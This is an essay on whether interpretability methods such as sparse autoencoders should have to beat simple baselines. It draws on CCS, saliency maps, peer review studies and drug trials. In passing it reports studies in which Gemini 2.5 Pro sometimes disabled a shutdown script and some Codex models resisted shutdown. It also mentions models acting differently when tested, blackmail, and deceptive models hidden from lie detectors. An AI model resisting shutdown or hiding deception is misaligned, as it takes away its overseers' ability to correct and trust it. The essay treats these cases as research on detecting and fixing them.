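Contrast-consistent search (CCS) did well in its first comparison and badly afterwards. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced it in 2022 as a way to find out what a language model takes to be true without using any labelled examples. For each question, they gave the model two versions of the text, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". They then trained a probe $p$ on the activations to make this quantity small:

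$$\mathcal{L} = \big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every answer. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that properties other than truth can satisfy this formula. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of the question, such as whether somebody called Alice would agree, a probe can output $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term is then zero, and so is the second, because one of the two outputs is always 0. A linear probe can't represent every such property, so they also ran experiments. When they added Alice's opinion to film reviews, the probe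 often picked up her opinion instead of the reviewer's. Earlier that year, Scott Emmons had found that plain principal component analysis on the differences between the two versions got nearly all of CCS's accuracy. The success seemed to come mostly from the paired texts, with very little from the new formula.

CCS would have passed a requirement to beat direct questioning but probably failed one to beat principal component analysis. Rejecting it would have lost less than it might seem. Paired texts have remained useful, and Anthropic used them to build its vectors for test awareness. Researchers have also continued to pursue the aim of CCS. In 2025, Wen and colleagues, including Burns, published an unsupervised method that replaced the probe with a search for labels that predict one another well. It matched training on correct labels on several tasks, but only for concepts that were already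 salient in the model, a limit close to the one Farquhar and colleagues had identified.

Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, and for years people judged them largely by eye. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change a great deal in both cases.

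Some of the maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's higher layers. Guided backpropagation, which draws especially crisp pictures, gave nearly the same picture as before, and a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced something similar. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks. Later researchers found faults in the checks, for instance that the result can depend on the task and on how one measures similarity between maps. The case against guided backpropagation still stands, because a separate mathematical analysis from the same year as the checks showed that it partly reconstructs the image. Grad-CAM is still widely used, and Marks and his colleagues used gradient methods in interpretability research to estimate which SAE latents affected a classifier.

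The field survived the check, which separated methods that had looked equally good. The methods that failed have not come back. Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs by training them on random networks.

### Why the famous cases cannot give a rate

People who argue against strict tests usually cite a list of rejected work that later proved valuable. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) gives a typical list. NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR at first rejected Adam, now among the most common ways to train a neural network, and also rejected distributed Shampoo, which later won a competition between training methods.

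The list has survivorship bias because it includes only papers whose methods eventually succeeded. It therefore can't show how often a field's test rejects good methods. Suppose the field remembers ten good methods that it wrongly rejected at first. The test rejected half of the good methods if ten others passed, but only 1% if 990 others did, and the list would be the same either way. The list also omits good methods that nobody revived, which would raise the rate, and it doesn't show how many bad methods the test stopped.

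Retellings of these stories also tend to leave out early signs of promise. Neural networks had succeeded at recognizing handwritten digits before the decade when they fell out of favor, and reviewers praised word2vec in the year they rejected it. Without those details, the early judges look more foolish than they were, and the researchers who persisted seem to have relied on conviction alone.

### Studies that counted the rejected papers

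A few researchers have tracked everything that a journal, conference or funder rejected. Almost all these studies concern reviewers' opinions of papers and proposals, which could be more or less accurate than a measured comparison with a baseline. But unlike the famous cases, these studies count the ordinary rejects.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the 946 they rejected. On average, rejected papers got fewer citations than accepted ones, and papers with lower reviewer scores got fewer than those with higher scores. Yet the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

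Missing the top 14 papers is too little evidence to show that the journals were biased against the best work. Had they picked 62 of the 800 or so published papers at random, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result does suggest that they were not especially good at spotting the very best papers, though they did accept the 15th, as Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?*. Citations may also be the wrong measure. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, replied as executive editor of *The BMJ*, one of the three journals, that its research editors choose papers for reasons such as their effect on medical practice, not for future citations.

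The figures also show that a false rejection rate is easy to misstate. If only the top 14 papers count as valuable, the journals rejected 100% of the valuable papers. But under 2% of the rejects that later appeared elsewhere were valuable, so an editor who reconsidered one at random would nearly always have wasted the effort. Critics of strict tests tend to quote the share of valuable work that was rejected, while defenders tend to quote the share of rejects that were valuable. In the invented field of 20 methods, the test rejected half of the valuable methods, and one in seven of the rejected methods was valuable.

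In ecology, Paine and Fox (2018) surveyed authors about the history of 10,580 published papers for *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers later received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. That figure probably overstates how well the journals judged papers, since a prominent journal brings its papers extra citations. The survey also covered only papers that were eventually published, and about three quarters of the authors contacted did not reply.

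Machine learning conferences come closest to the case of SAEs. In 2014, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions, and they disagreed on 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence tried to trace all 1,678 of that year's submissions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Reviewers' quality scores had no detectable relation to later citations among accepted papers and a weak one (a correlation of 0.22) among rejected papers, so reviewers were somewhat better at recognising poor papers than at ranking good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence could find only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and the contents of the other 584 are unknown.

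Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked at all 36,113 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 to identify which ones changed the direction of later work, comparing the papers that led up to each submission with those that followed from it. Reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with this measure, and accepted and rejected papers had about the same average. However, the measure covers only 62% of the submissions, and it placed one celebrated paper on image generation in the bottom 30%. Most of the submissions missing from the citation data are rejected papers that never appeared anywhere else.

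When reviewing is inconsistent, a good paper that one conference rejects may be accepted by another. If it has an even chance at each conference and the decisions are independent, three attempts leave it unpublished only one time in eight. Cortes and Lawrence argue for the same reason that, since mistakes are inevitable, it may be better for different committees to make different ones. A standard benchmark removes the luck, but a method that does badly on it for an irrelevant reason, as neural networks did on Caltech-101, will do badly every time.

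Rejection by a journal also rarely ends a line of work, since the research is already complete, but refusing to fund a proposal often does. Clancy describes a rare chance to see what such proposals produce when they are funded. In 2009, the United States government's stimulus bill gave the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, money for projects it would normally have turned down. Park, Lee and Kim later found that a normally funded project had a 7% chance of producing a paper in the most cited 5%, compared with 4% for a project funded only because of the stimulus.

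This is close to the experiment proposed earlier, in which a funder keeps funding a sample of the methods that fail its test to learn what it has been missing. The projects the reviewers picked were better on the whole, but the ones they would have refused were more than half as likely as those to produce a top paper. In the invented field, methods that failed the test were 43% as likely to be valuable as methods that passed. The stimulus projects were not a random sample of refusals and were probably more promising than the typical one.

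### New ideas and slow recognition

The rate for unusual work can be worse than the average, and a baseline requirement threatens that kind of work most. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 research papers from 2001. They called a paper novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher the further apart those journals were. By this measure, 89% of papers had no novelty, and the top 1% in each subject counted as highly novel.

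Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than other papers of reaching the most cited 1% of their subject, but also 15% higher odds of being among the least cited tenth. They were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first couple of years, and became clearly more likely only from the fourth year. Their odds of being a hit in other fields were 95% higher, but they had no advantage in their own field even after 15 years.

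An assessment after two years, or one that asked only specialists in the same field, would therefore undervalue this kind of work. But if about 1% of ordinary papers become hits, 57% higher odds raise the share for highly novel papers to just under 1.6%, so more than 98% of them still don't. Novelty justifies waiting a little longer before judging a paper, but it is weak evidence that the paper will succeed. The study also excludes papers that no journal published, and it measures novelty by unusual combinations of references, which are only a rough proxy for new ideas.

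Reviewers seem to be harder on novelty in research proposals than in finished papers. The University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022) describes a study of more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to biology and physics journals. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. For proposals, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan cite work by Boudreau and colleagues in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel ideas. The difference makes sense, since only the finished paper has results to show. It suggests that novel ideas are most at risk at the start, when a baseline requirement for a new method would also apply.

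### What the later winners had in common

Neural vision and neural translation both improved faster than their rivals as data and computing grew. This best explains why they won, but it was only partly visible early on. Translation researchers could train on a thousandth of their text, then a hundredth, and measure the improvement. Vision researchers in 2006 had no labelled collection on the scale of ImageNet, so nobody could have measured the improvement at the scale that mattered.

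The methods that eventually won were also useful for something while they were still losing. Neural networks read cheques, and neural translation models improved the phrase-based systems that were beating them. Mamba generated text about five times faster than a comparable Transformer. Funders could check these results at the time, which gave them a reason to continue. But a useful side result doesn't guarantee later success. Capsule networks, which Hinton's group introduced in their modern form in 2017, had an error of 5.2% at telling apart two overlapping handwritten digits, against 8.1% for an ordinary network. On small colour photographs, their error was 10.6%, when ordinary networks were under 4%. They have remained a niche despite having a famous advocate and many followers.

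Capsule networks are also a reason for caution about the third feature in these stories, a small group with the means to carry on. Every revived method had such a group, because it could not have been revived without one, but methods that went nowhere often had one too. A group's persistence means that a method will get its chance, but it is little evidence that the method deserves one. Researchers may still know something about their own work that reviewers don't. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports on authors who ranked their own submissions to a 2023 conference. Their highest-ranked papers got significantly more citations over the following 16 months than their lowest-ranked ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. But authors were ranking their papers against each other, which is easier than judging a favourite method against a rival's, and some of the difference in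 citations may come from authors promoting the papers they liked best.

The kind of test a method failed may be the most useful way to tell the later winners from the losers. Neural networks lost on accuracy when they had too little data, and more data could fix that. CCS and guided backpropagation failed tests of whether they measured what their users thought they measured. More data would not have helped CCS, since Alice's opinion satisfies its formula as well as the truth does. A funder could have seen this at the time by asking what would have to change for each method to win.

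SAEs have had both kinds of loss. They lost to linear probes on accuracy, while their results on random networks are more like the trouble with saliency maps. In October 2023, nobody had a scaling curve for SAEs on a practical task. A funder could have seen a side result, that people could describe SAE latents far better than they could describe neurons, and that several groups wanted to continue. Neural networks in 2006 and capsule networks in 2017 also had a side result and several groups that wanted to continue.

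## How strict baselines should be in exploratory and in applied work

People who worked on SAEs, or criticised them, have since proposed more specific rules for deciding which research to continue. Hardly anyone objects to comparing a method with simpler ones, but people disagree about how early to do it. They also disagree about whether exploratory work, which tries to find out what is there, should have to outperform simpler methods in the same way as applied work, which tries to do a stated job better.

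### Six months with the wrong measure

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team harshly criticized its own 2024 work. It had adopted SAEs hoping to turn any activation into something people could read. Six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether that hope was realistic. The team had shown that SAEs still worked on very large models and had found designs that lost less information for a given number of active latents. But perfect reconstruction was unattainable, and nobody knew how a somewhat smaller error would affect someone using the SAE.

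The team now calls this a serious tactical error. It thinks it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day, Nanda said the work became more productive once the team stopped asking whether it was on track to fully decompose the model and started asking what it could do with SAEs.

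This is the most direct testimony on the counterfactual, and it favours early comparisons, though with the benefit of hindsight. An early note from Google DeepMind describes a small comparison of the kind the team later wished for, between SAEs and existing steering vectors on GPT-2-XL. A single SAE latent for anger steered clearly better than the anger vector, while the SAE's reconstruction of the wedding vector steered slightly worse than the original. A team with only those two results would have had no obvious reason to stop, so the proxy tasks would have needed to be larger and better chosen than the first ones available.

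The effort at stake was small in absolute terms. In April 2024, Anthropic's team estimated on the Transformer Circuits Thread that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Anthropic had 17 of them. Even if all 50 people had worked only on SAEs for six months, the total would have been 25 researcher-years, and many of those people were doing other things.

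### Whether the outcome was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, commented under the Google DeepMind piece that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems for this reason, and he blamed the field's enthusiasm partly on its habit of worshipping geniuses.

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott set out a case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind could capture what the weights do. A short explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the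 sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, but the team's explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field should get less funding because of this record.

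Hendrycks was right that SAEs would disappoint on practical tasks, but that result doesn't quite follow from his main argument. He argues against trying to explain a whole model, and an SAE could detect harmful requests well without explaining anything else. His list of failures is also selective. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, draws the opposite conclusion from number theory, information theory and neural networks, all of which people once dismissed as irrelevant. Neither list can show how often early doubts turn out to be correct.

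Potts co-wrote AxBench, so he is not an uncritical supporter of SAEs. He has watched several unfashionable subjects take over his field, so he is reluctant to dismiss whole areas of research and prefers to judge individual claims. Baseline comparisons suit this approach because each one tests a single claim about a single method.

Four months after the article concluded that interpretability had produced roughly no returns, Anthropic published its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The audit only partly contradicts Hendrycks, because the steering vector that worked best came from two prompts. That approach is similar to representation engineering, which he helped develop and which the article recommends as an alternative.

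### Simple methods first, then a deadline

Under Google DeepMind's rules, a team first chooses a task and asks whether succeeding at it would make anyone more confident about the real goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.

Next they try whatever takes the least work, such as prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's written reasoning. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal after a warning that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They stopped there and never examined the activations. (Palisade Research later found that some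 of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.)

If the standard methods fail on a task that matters, researchers should work out why, try to fix the problem, and compare the result with the old methods. The rule does not exclude methods for being complicated, and the team would welcome a complicated method that was shown to work.

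Exploratory projects can start without a task, but they have a deadline. The team aims for two weeks. The researchers then step back, ideally with someone from outside the project, and look for a task on which their findings make a difference. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once. The team describes the deadline differently when the same piece addresses the worry that it kills slow ideas. There it is a time to check in, after which anyone with fresh ideas or signs of progress may continue, and slow work such as developing new architectures can have a longer period. The difference matters because the deadline as first described is close to a requirement to beat a baseline, not just a reminder to think.

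The final task can be as modest as predicting that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect, but the team doesn't want evidence stated only in interpretability terms. A latent whose top examples seem to be about tests is weaker evidence than a vector, made from test-related prompts, that changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

The importance of baselines depends on what researchers claim. They have to compare their method with others if they claim it is better, but to support a claim that they have understood something, they mainly have to show that their explanation makes correct, nontrivial predictions.

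One of the team's own examples shows how easily these two kinds of claim are confused. Students it supervised were using SAEs to study hallucinations when they found latents that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Turning these latents up or down made the model invent answers or say "I don't know" to easy questions. The claim about the model passes the test because the intervention had the predicted effect. But the team thinks the project mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for making discoveries. That is a claim about a method, and the piece mentions no comparison with another way of finding the same thing.

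### A team that leaves the task until last

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the Sonnet 4.5 steering work, follows looser rules. Its five members pick an interesting question or behaviour and try things until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too early.

One project that he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers worked for a month or two without a definite goal before they noticed that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to measure how much the model was behaving as the Assistant. They then had a task, which was to hold that direction at a high value and see whether the model became harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's authors grant that the project might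 have gone nowhere if it had begun by looking for a task. It could also have missed their deadline, which allows two weeks and one two-week extension, or a month at most.

They attribute the team's success to its early access to new models, where almost any investigation finds something, and to its unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. They accept both advantages as reasons to relax the deadline but doubt that many other researchers have them. A funder can easily check whether researchers have early access, but good judgement is much harder to check because funders mostly infer it from past successes, and a newcomer has none.

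### Discoveries without a stated use

Commenting on the Google DeepMind piece, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that asking for a path to impact, a broader demand than baselines, steers people away from major discoveries, especially if the impact must come within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world. He also worried that research on a goal such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested could drift from fixing models towards producing evidence to persuade politicians.

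Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress in the world comes from incremental work, so people who think such work can make AI safer should generally prefer it. Much of their exchange was about whether incremental work can make AI safer, which has little to do with baselines. People have good reason to tolerate years without results if they believe that only a deep theory of intelligence will help, but not if they expect many small improvements to add up.

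Newton's example is a better argument against requiring research to be useful than against requiring it to be tested. Astronomers could check his mechanics' predictions against those of rival theories, whatever purpose anyone thought the mechanics served. Google DeepMind likewise says that researchers who simply want to understand networks can largely ignore its advice about impact, but should still validate their findings on objective tasks.

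Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the same piece with the story of Galileo. In 1609, Galileo heard of the Dutch spyglass, built his own, and increased its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian senators ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Similarly, Bau wants interpretability researchers to follow their curiosity about what thinking is.

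The story fits a strict baseline rule better than Bau may have intended. By the time Galileo looked at Jupiter, his telescope had already beaten the naked eye and the Dutch version at spotting ships, which the senators cared about. He had good reason to trust it, although some of his contemporaries still doubted what it showed in the sky. In 2023, SAEs had not beaten existing methods at any comparable task. The example does count against a rule that would have limited the telescope to the uses that justified it, but the Google DeepMind team doesn't propose one. They say that part of the field should do undirected research, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They want a shift away from it because they think researchers already find it more appealing than its results justify.

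### Strict measures of understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI agrees that a field needs good feedback but disputes that the feedback has to come from practical tasks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted four days after the Google DeepMind piece, he defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work and proposes measuring progress towards that goal directly.

One of his measures tests written descriptions of when each latent is active. Someone predicts the latents' activity from the descriptions alone and replaces the real values in the model with the predictions. If the descriptions are correct and complete, the model should work as well as before. Another measure tests a circuit, the set of parts that supposedly produces some behaviour, by disabling or scrambling everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows that behaviour.

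These tests are harsh. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest available measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now and gradually tighten them. As evidence of progress, he compares a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour with recent explanations of similarly complex behaviours. The 2022 explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, while the recent ones need about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the recent work trained new models that were easier to interpret.

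If every method scores zero on a measure, researchers can't use it to decide which one to drop, so it would not have killed SAEs in 2023 or given anyone a reason to look elsewhere. Researchers at Google DeepMind say that ambitious work, like any other, should have to show benefits on tasks. A critic under Gao's post doubted that full understanding was possible, since a person can't hold all the detail a model contains. Gao's reply to this sort of doubt is that full understanding may be impossible, but the potential benefit justifies trying.

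In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, which Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argued that a young field should be suspicious of its own metrics. Before researchers know what they are looking at, a single score leaves out most of it, and measuring that score carefully doesn't help if it tracks the wrong thing. Their example was a change to the SAE training penalty at Anthropic. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers didn't discover that the statistics were misleading until they read through the latents.

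They suggest using what they call the signal of structure instead of early metrics. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the pattern was too detailed to be noise or a fault in the lens, so it didn't matter how many dull specimens he had looked at first. This works only if the structure doesn't come from somewhere else, as it does in saliency maps that mostly reproduce the original photograph.

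SAEs had a similar problem. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on a random network, the latents could still look meaningful. This standard therefore also needs a baseline, but a random network suits it better than prompting does.

### A checklist that counts prompting as the opponent

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge research by what it allows people to do. Under their checklist, researchers should name the problem they hope to solve, decide who would use the result, propose a specific action, and test it on large models with realistic data. Under the last item, a successful method should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in other settings, leave the model's other abilities intact, and produce explanations that its users find helpful.

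Critics complain that interpretability researchers have been "grading on a curve" by comparing their methods only with one another. This describes the 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders fairly well. The complaint is plainly right when someone is choosing a tool to steer a model.

Orgad and colleagues also say that exploratory work with no immediate use is essential. Their example is a 2021 paper that described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory that looks up stored values. It recommended no particular action, but in 2022 other researchers drew on the idea to edit facts inside a model. The 2021 paper would have scored low on the checklist and the 2022 paper high, although the second depended on the first.

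That does little harm if researchers use the checklist to plan their next step, but it could do more if reviewers use it to score papers. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. A workshop on that subject may reasonably apply this standard, but a major conference or the field's main funder would exclude a lot of early work by doing the same.

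### When the test stops tracking the goal

Any of these rules can fail because a measure tends to become less informative once people try to maximise it (Goodhart's law). Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

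The Sonnet 4.5 audit could have gone wrong in the same way. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they might well have found one that simply added misbehaviour. The paper therefore says that researchers may tune a vector to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, but should only measure the misbehaviour rate, not tune for it.

Their general remedy is for researchers to keep looking for ways the task might differ from the goal, and to change the task when it does. Amer (2026), in *Balancing rigor and utility*, supports the overall approach but finds this remedy inadequate because the piece gives no method for telling when a task has diverged from the goal. A team could spend months improving at the wrong thing before noticing.

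A commenter on the Google DeepMind piece suggested a partial answer, which is to give a current model a trait that future models are expected to have. For instance, researchers can get some models to reveal secrets by forcing the answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is". A smarter model might recognize this, so the commenter proposed teaching a current model about the trick and checking whether the trick still works. This can reveal a bad task early if someone has correctly guessed how future models will differ.

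Goodhart's law is a weak reason to avoid evaluating methods on tasks, because SAE researchers in 2024 were already optimizing a poor proxy, reconstruction error.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a field that tries both to learn how models work and to improve some safety metric ends up doing only the second, because numbers are easier to show. Interpretability research then has to compete with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs and so avoid the extra work of studying its internals. The projects that survive are those that beat the black-box methods, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding of how models work.

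Google DeepMind's piece had already answered part of this. Tasks can test understanding, as in the auditing game or in predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a bad behaviour. Black-box methods can also produce understanding. In the shutdown case, a few paragraphs of the model's reasoning explained its behaviour well enough for researchers to fix it.

Yet the auditing game also shows that a method can meet one goal without meeting the other. Google DeepMind concedes that some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search for obviously suspicious documents in the training data. Such a search reveals the model's objective but much less about how the model represents it, which an auditor without the data would need to know. The objection that baselines crowd out other methods therefore seems strongest when a baseline succeeds by using something that won't be available later.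 Testing the baseline with and without the training data would show how much it depends on that data.

### How drug trials separate early questions from late ones

Medicine has long had strict rules for dropping candidate drugs, and it applies them in stages. In phase 1, researchers give a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they look for signs that it has any effect on the disease, typically in up to a few hundred patients. They normally don't have to show how the drug compares with the existing treatment or a placebo until phase 3, which involves hundreds or thousands of patients.

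The researchers also decide before they start what result will end the trial. In 1989 the statistician Richard Simon published a two-stage design that cancer researchers still use in phase 2. Suppose a drug is worthless if it shrinks tumours in 10% of patients and worth pursuing if it does so in 30%. One version of the design treats ten patients and stops if no more than one of them responds. If the true response rate is $p$, the chance of stopping at that point is

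$$P(\text{stop}) = (1-p)^{10} + 10\,p\,(1-p)^9$$

The trial has a 74% chance of stopping early if the drug is worthless and a 15% chance if it is good. If the trial continues, it treats 19 more patients and rejects the drug unless at least six of the 29 respond. Over both stages, the design rejects the good drug about 20% of the time.

The people running a drug trial can choose their rate of false rejection in advance because they know what counts as a response and the drug doesn't change during the trial. Nobody has managed this for alignment methods. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example, changed every few months, and researchers still disagree about what counts as success. A research funder could take up the questions in the same order and write down a stopping rule, but it would have to guess the error rate.

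Drug trials also show how proxy tasks can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had had heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. When a large American trial counted deaths, 63 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. Medical researchers could discover that the proxy had misled them by running this later trial. Alignment researchers can't yet run an equivalent test of methods meant for future models, which is why Amer's question about failing proxies is so hard to answer.

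### Sparse autoencoders in October 2023

Suppose a team lead had read the paper by Bricken and colleagues on the day it came out and used each of these rules to decide whether to work on SAEs. This is a slightly unfair test of some of the rules, which date from two years later and assume more capable models.

| Rule | What the team would have done | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, goal of detecting named concepts | Tried prompts and linear probes first | Probes work well, so no SAE |
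| Google DeepMind, goal of finding unnamed concepts | Tried clustering and principal components first | A case for building an SAE |
| Orgad and colleagues, as a condition of success | Compared SAEs with prompting and fine-tuning on a realistic model | SAEs probably lose |
| AI Frontiers | Set funding by interpretability's past record | Little or no work on SAEs |
| Gao | Replaced activations with ones predicted from descriptions | Very low score, but work continues |
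| Olah and Jermyn | Inspected latents and ruled out other sources of structure | Work continues |

The first two rows both follow the rule of trying simple methods first, but the goal the team wrote down at the start determines which simple methods it tries. Google DeepMind's team had wanted an interpretable version of any activation, which is closer to the second goal, so it might have followed its later rules and still built SAEs. It would have discovered earlier, though, that they were poor detectors.

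The rules about settings would have caused more trouble. Google DeepMind now holds work on tiny models to a higher standard because the findings may not carry over to large ones, and Anthropic's paper used a one-layer model. Under that rule, the team would have had to justify the small model carefully or move at once to a larger one, which would have needed far more computing before anyone knew whether SAEs worked at that scale. Anthropic instead scaled up in steps, and its next model had eight layers. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes much the same result as before, with interpretable latents but no clear evidence that they were the model's "true features".

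A two-week deadline would have been very tight in 2023, when few trained SAEs were publicly available and a team would have had to train its own. Even a team that already has SAEs can reach the wrong answer in two weeks. Kantamneni and Engels' two-week sprint favoured SAE probes, but their longer study reversed that result. A deadline of a few months, with a result that the team had agreed would end the project, would have suited the method better.

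A staged trial would first have tested whether SAEs found anything real that people hadn't been looking for. They later did so several times, for instance by exposing flaws in datasets, which would have been enough to pass that phase. A later phase would have tested whether SAEs found more than a simpler method in the same amount of time. That result is much less certain, because logistic regression could expose some of the same flaws.
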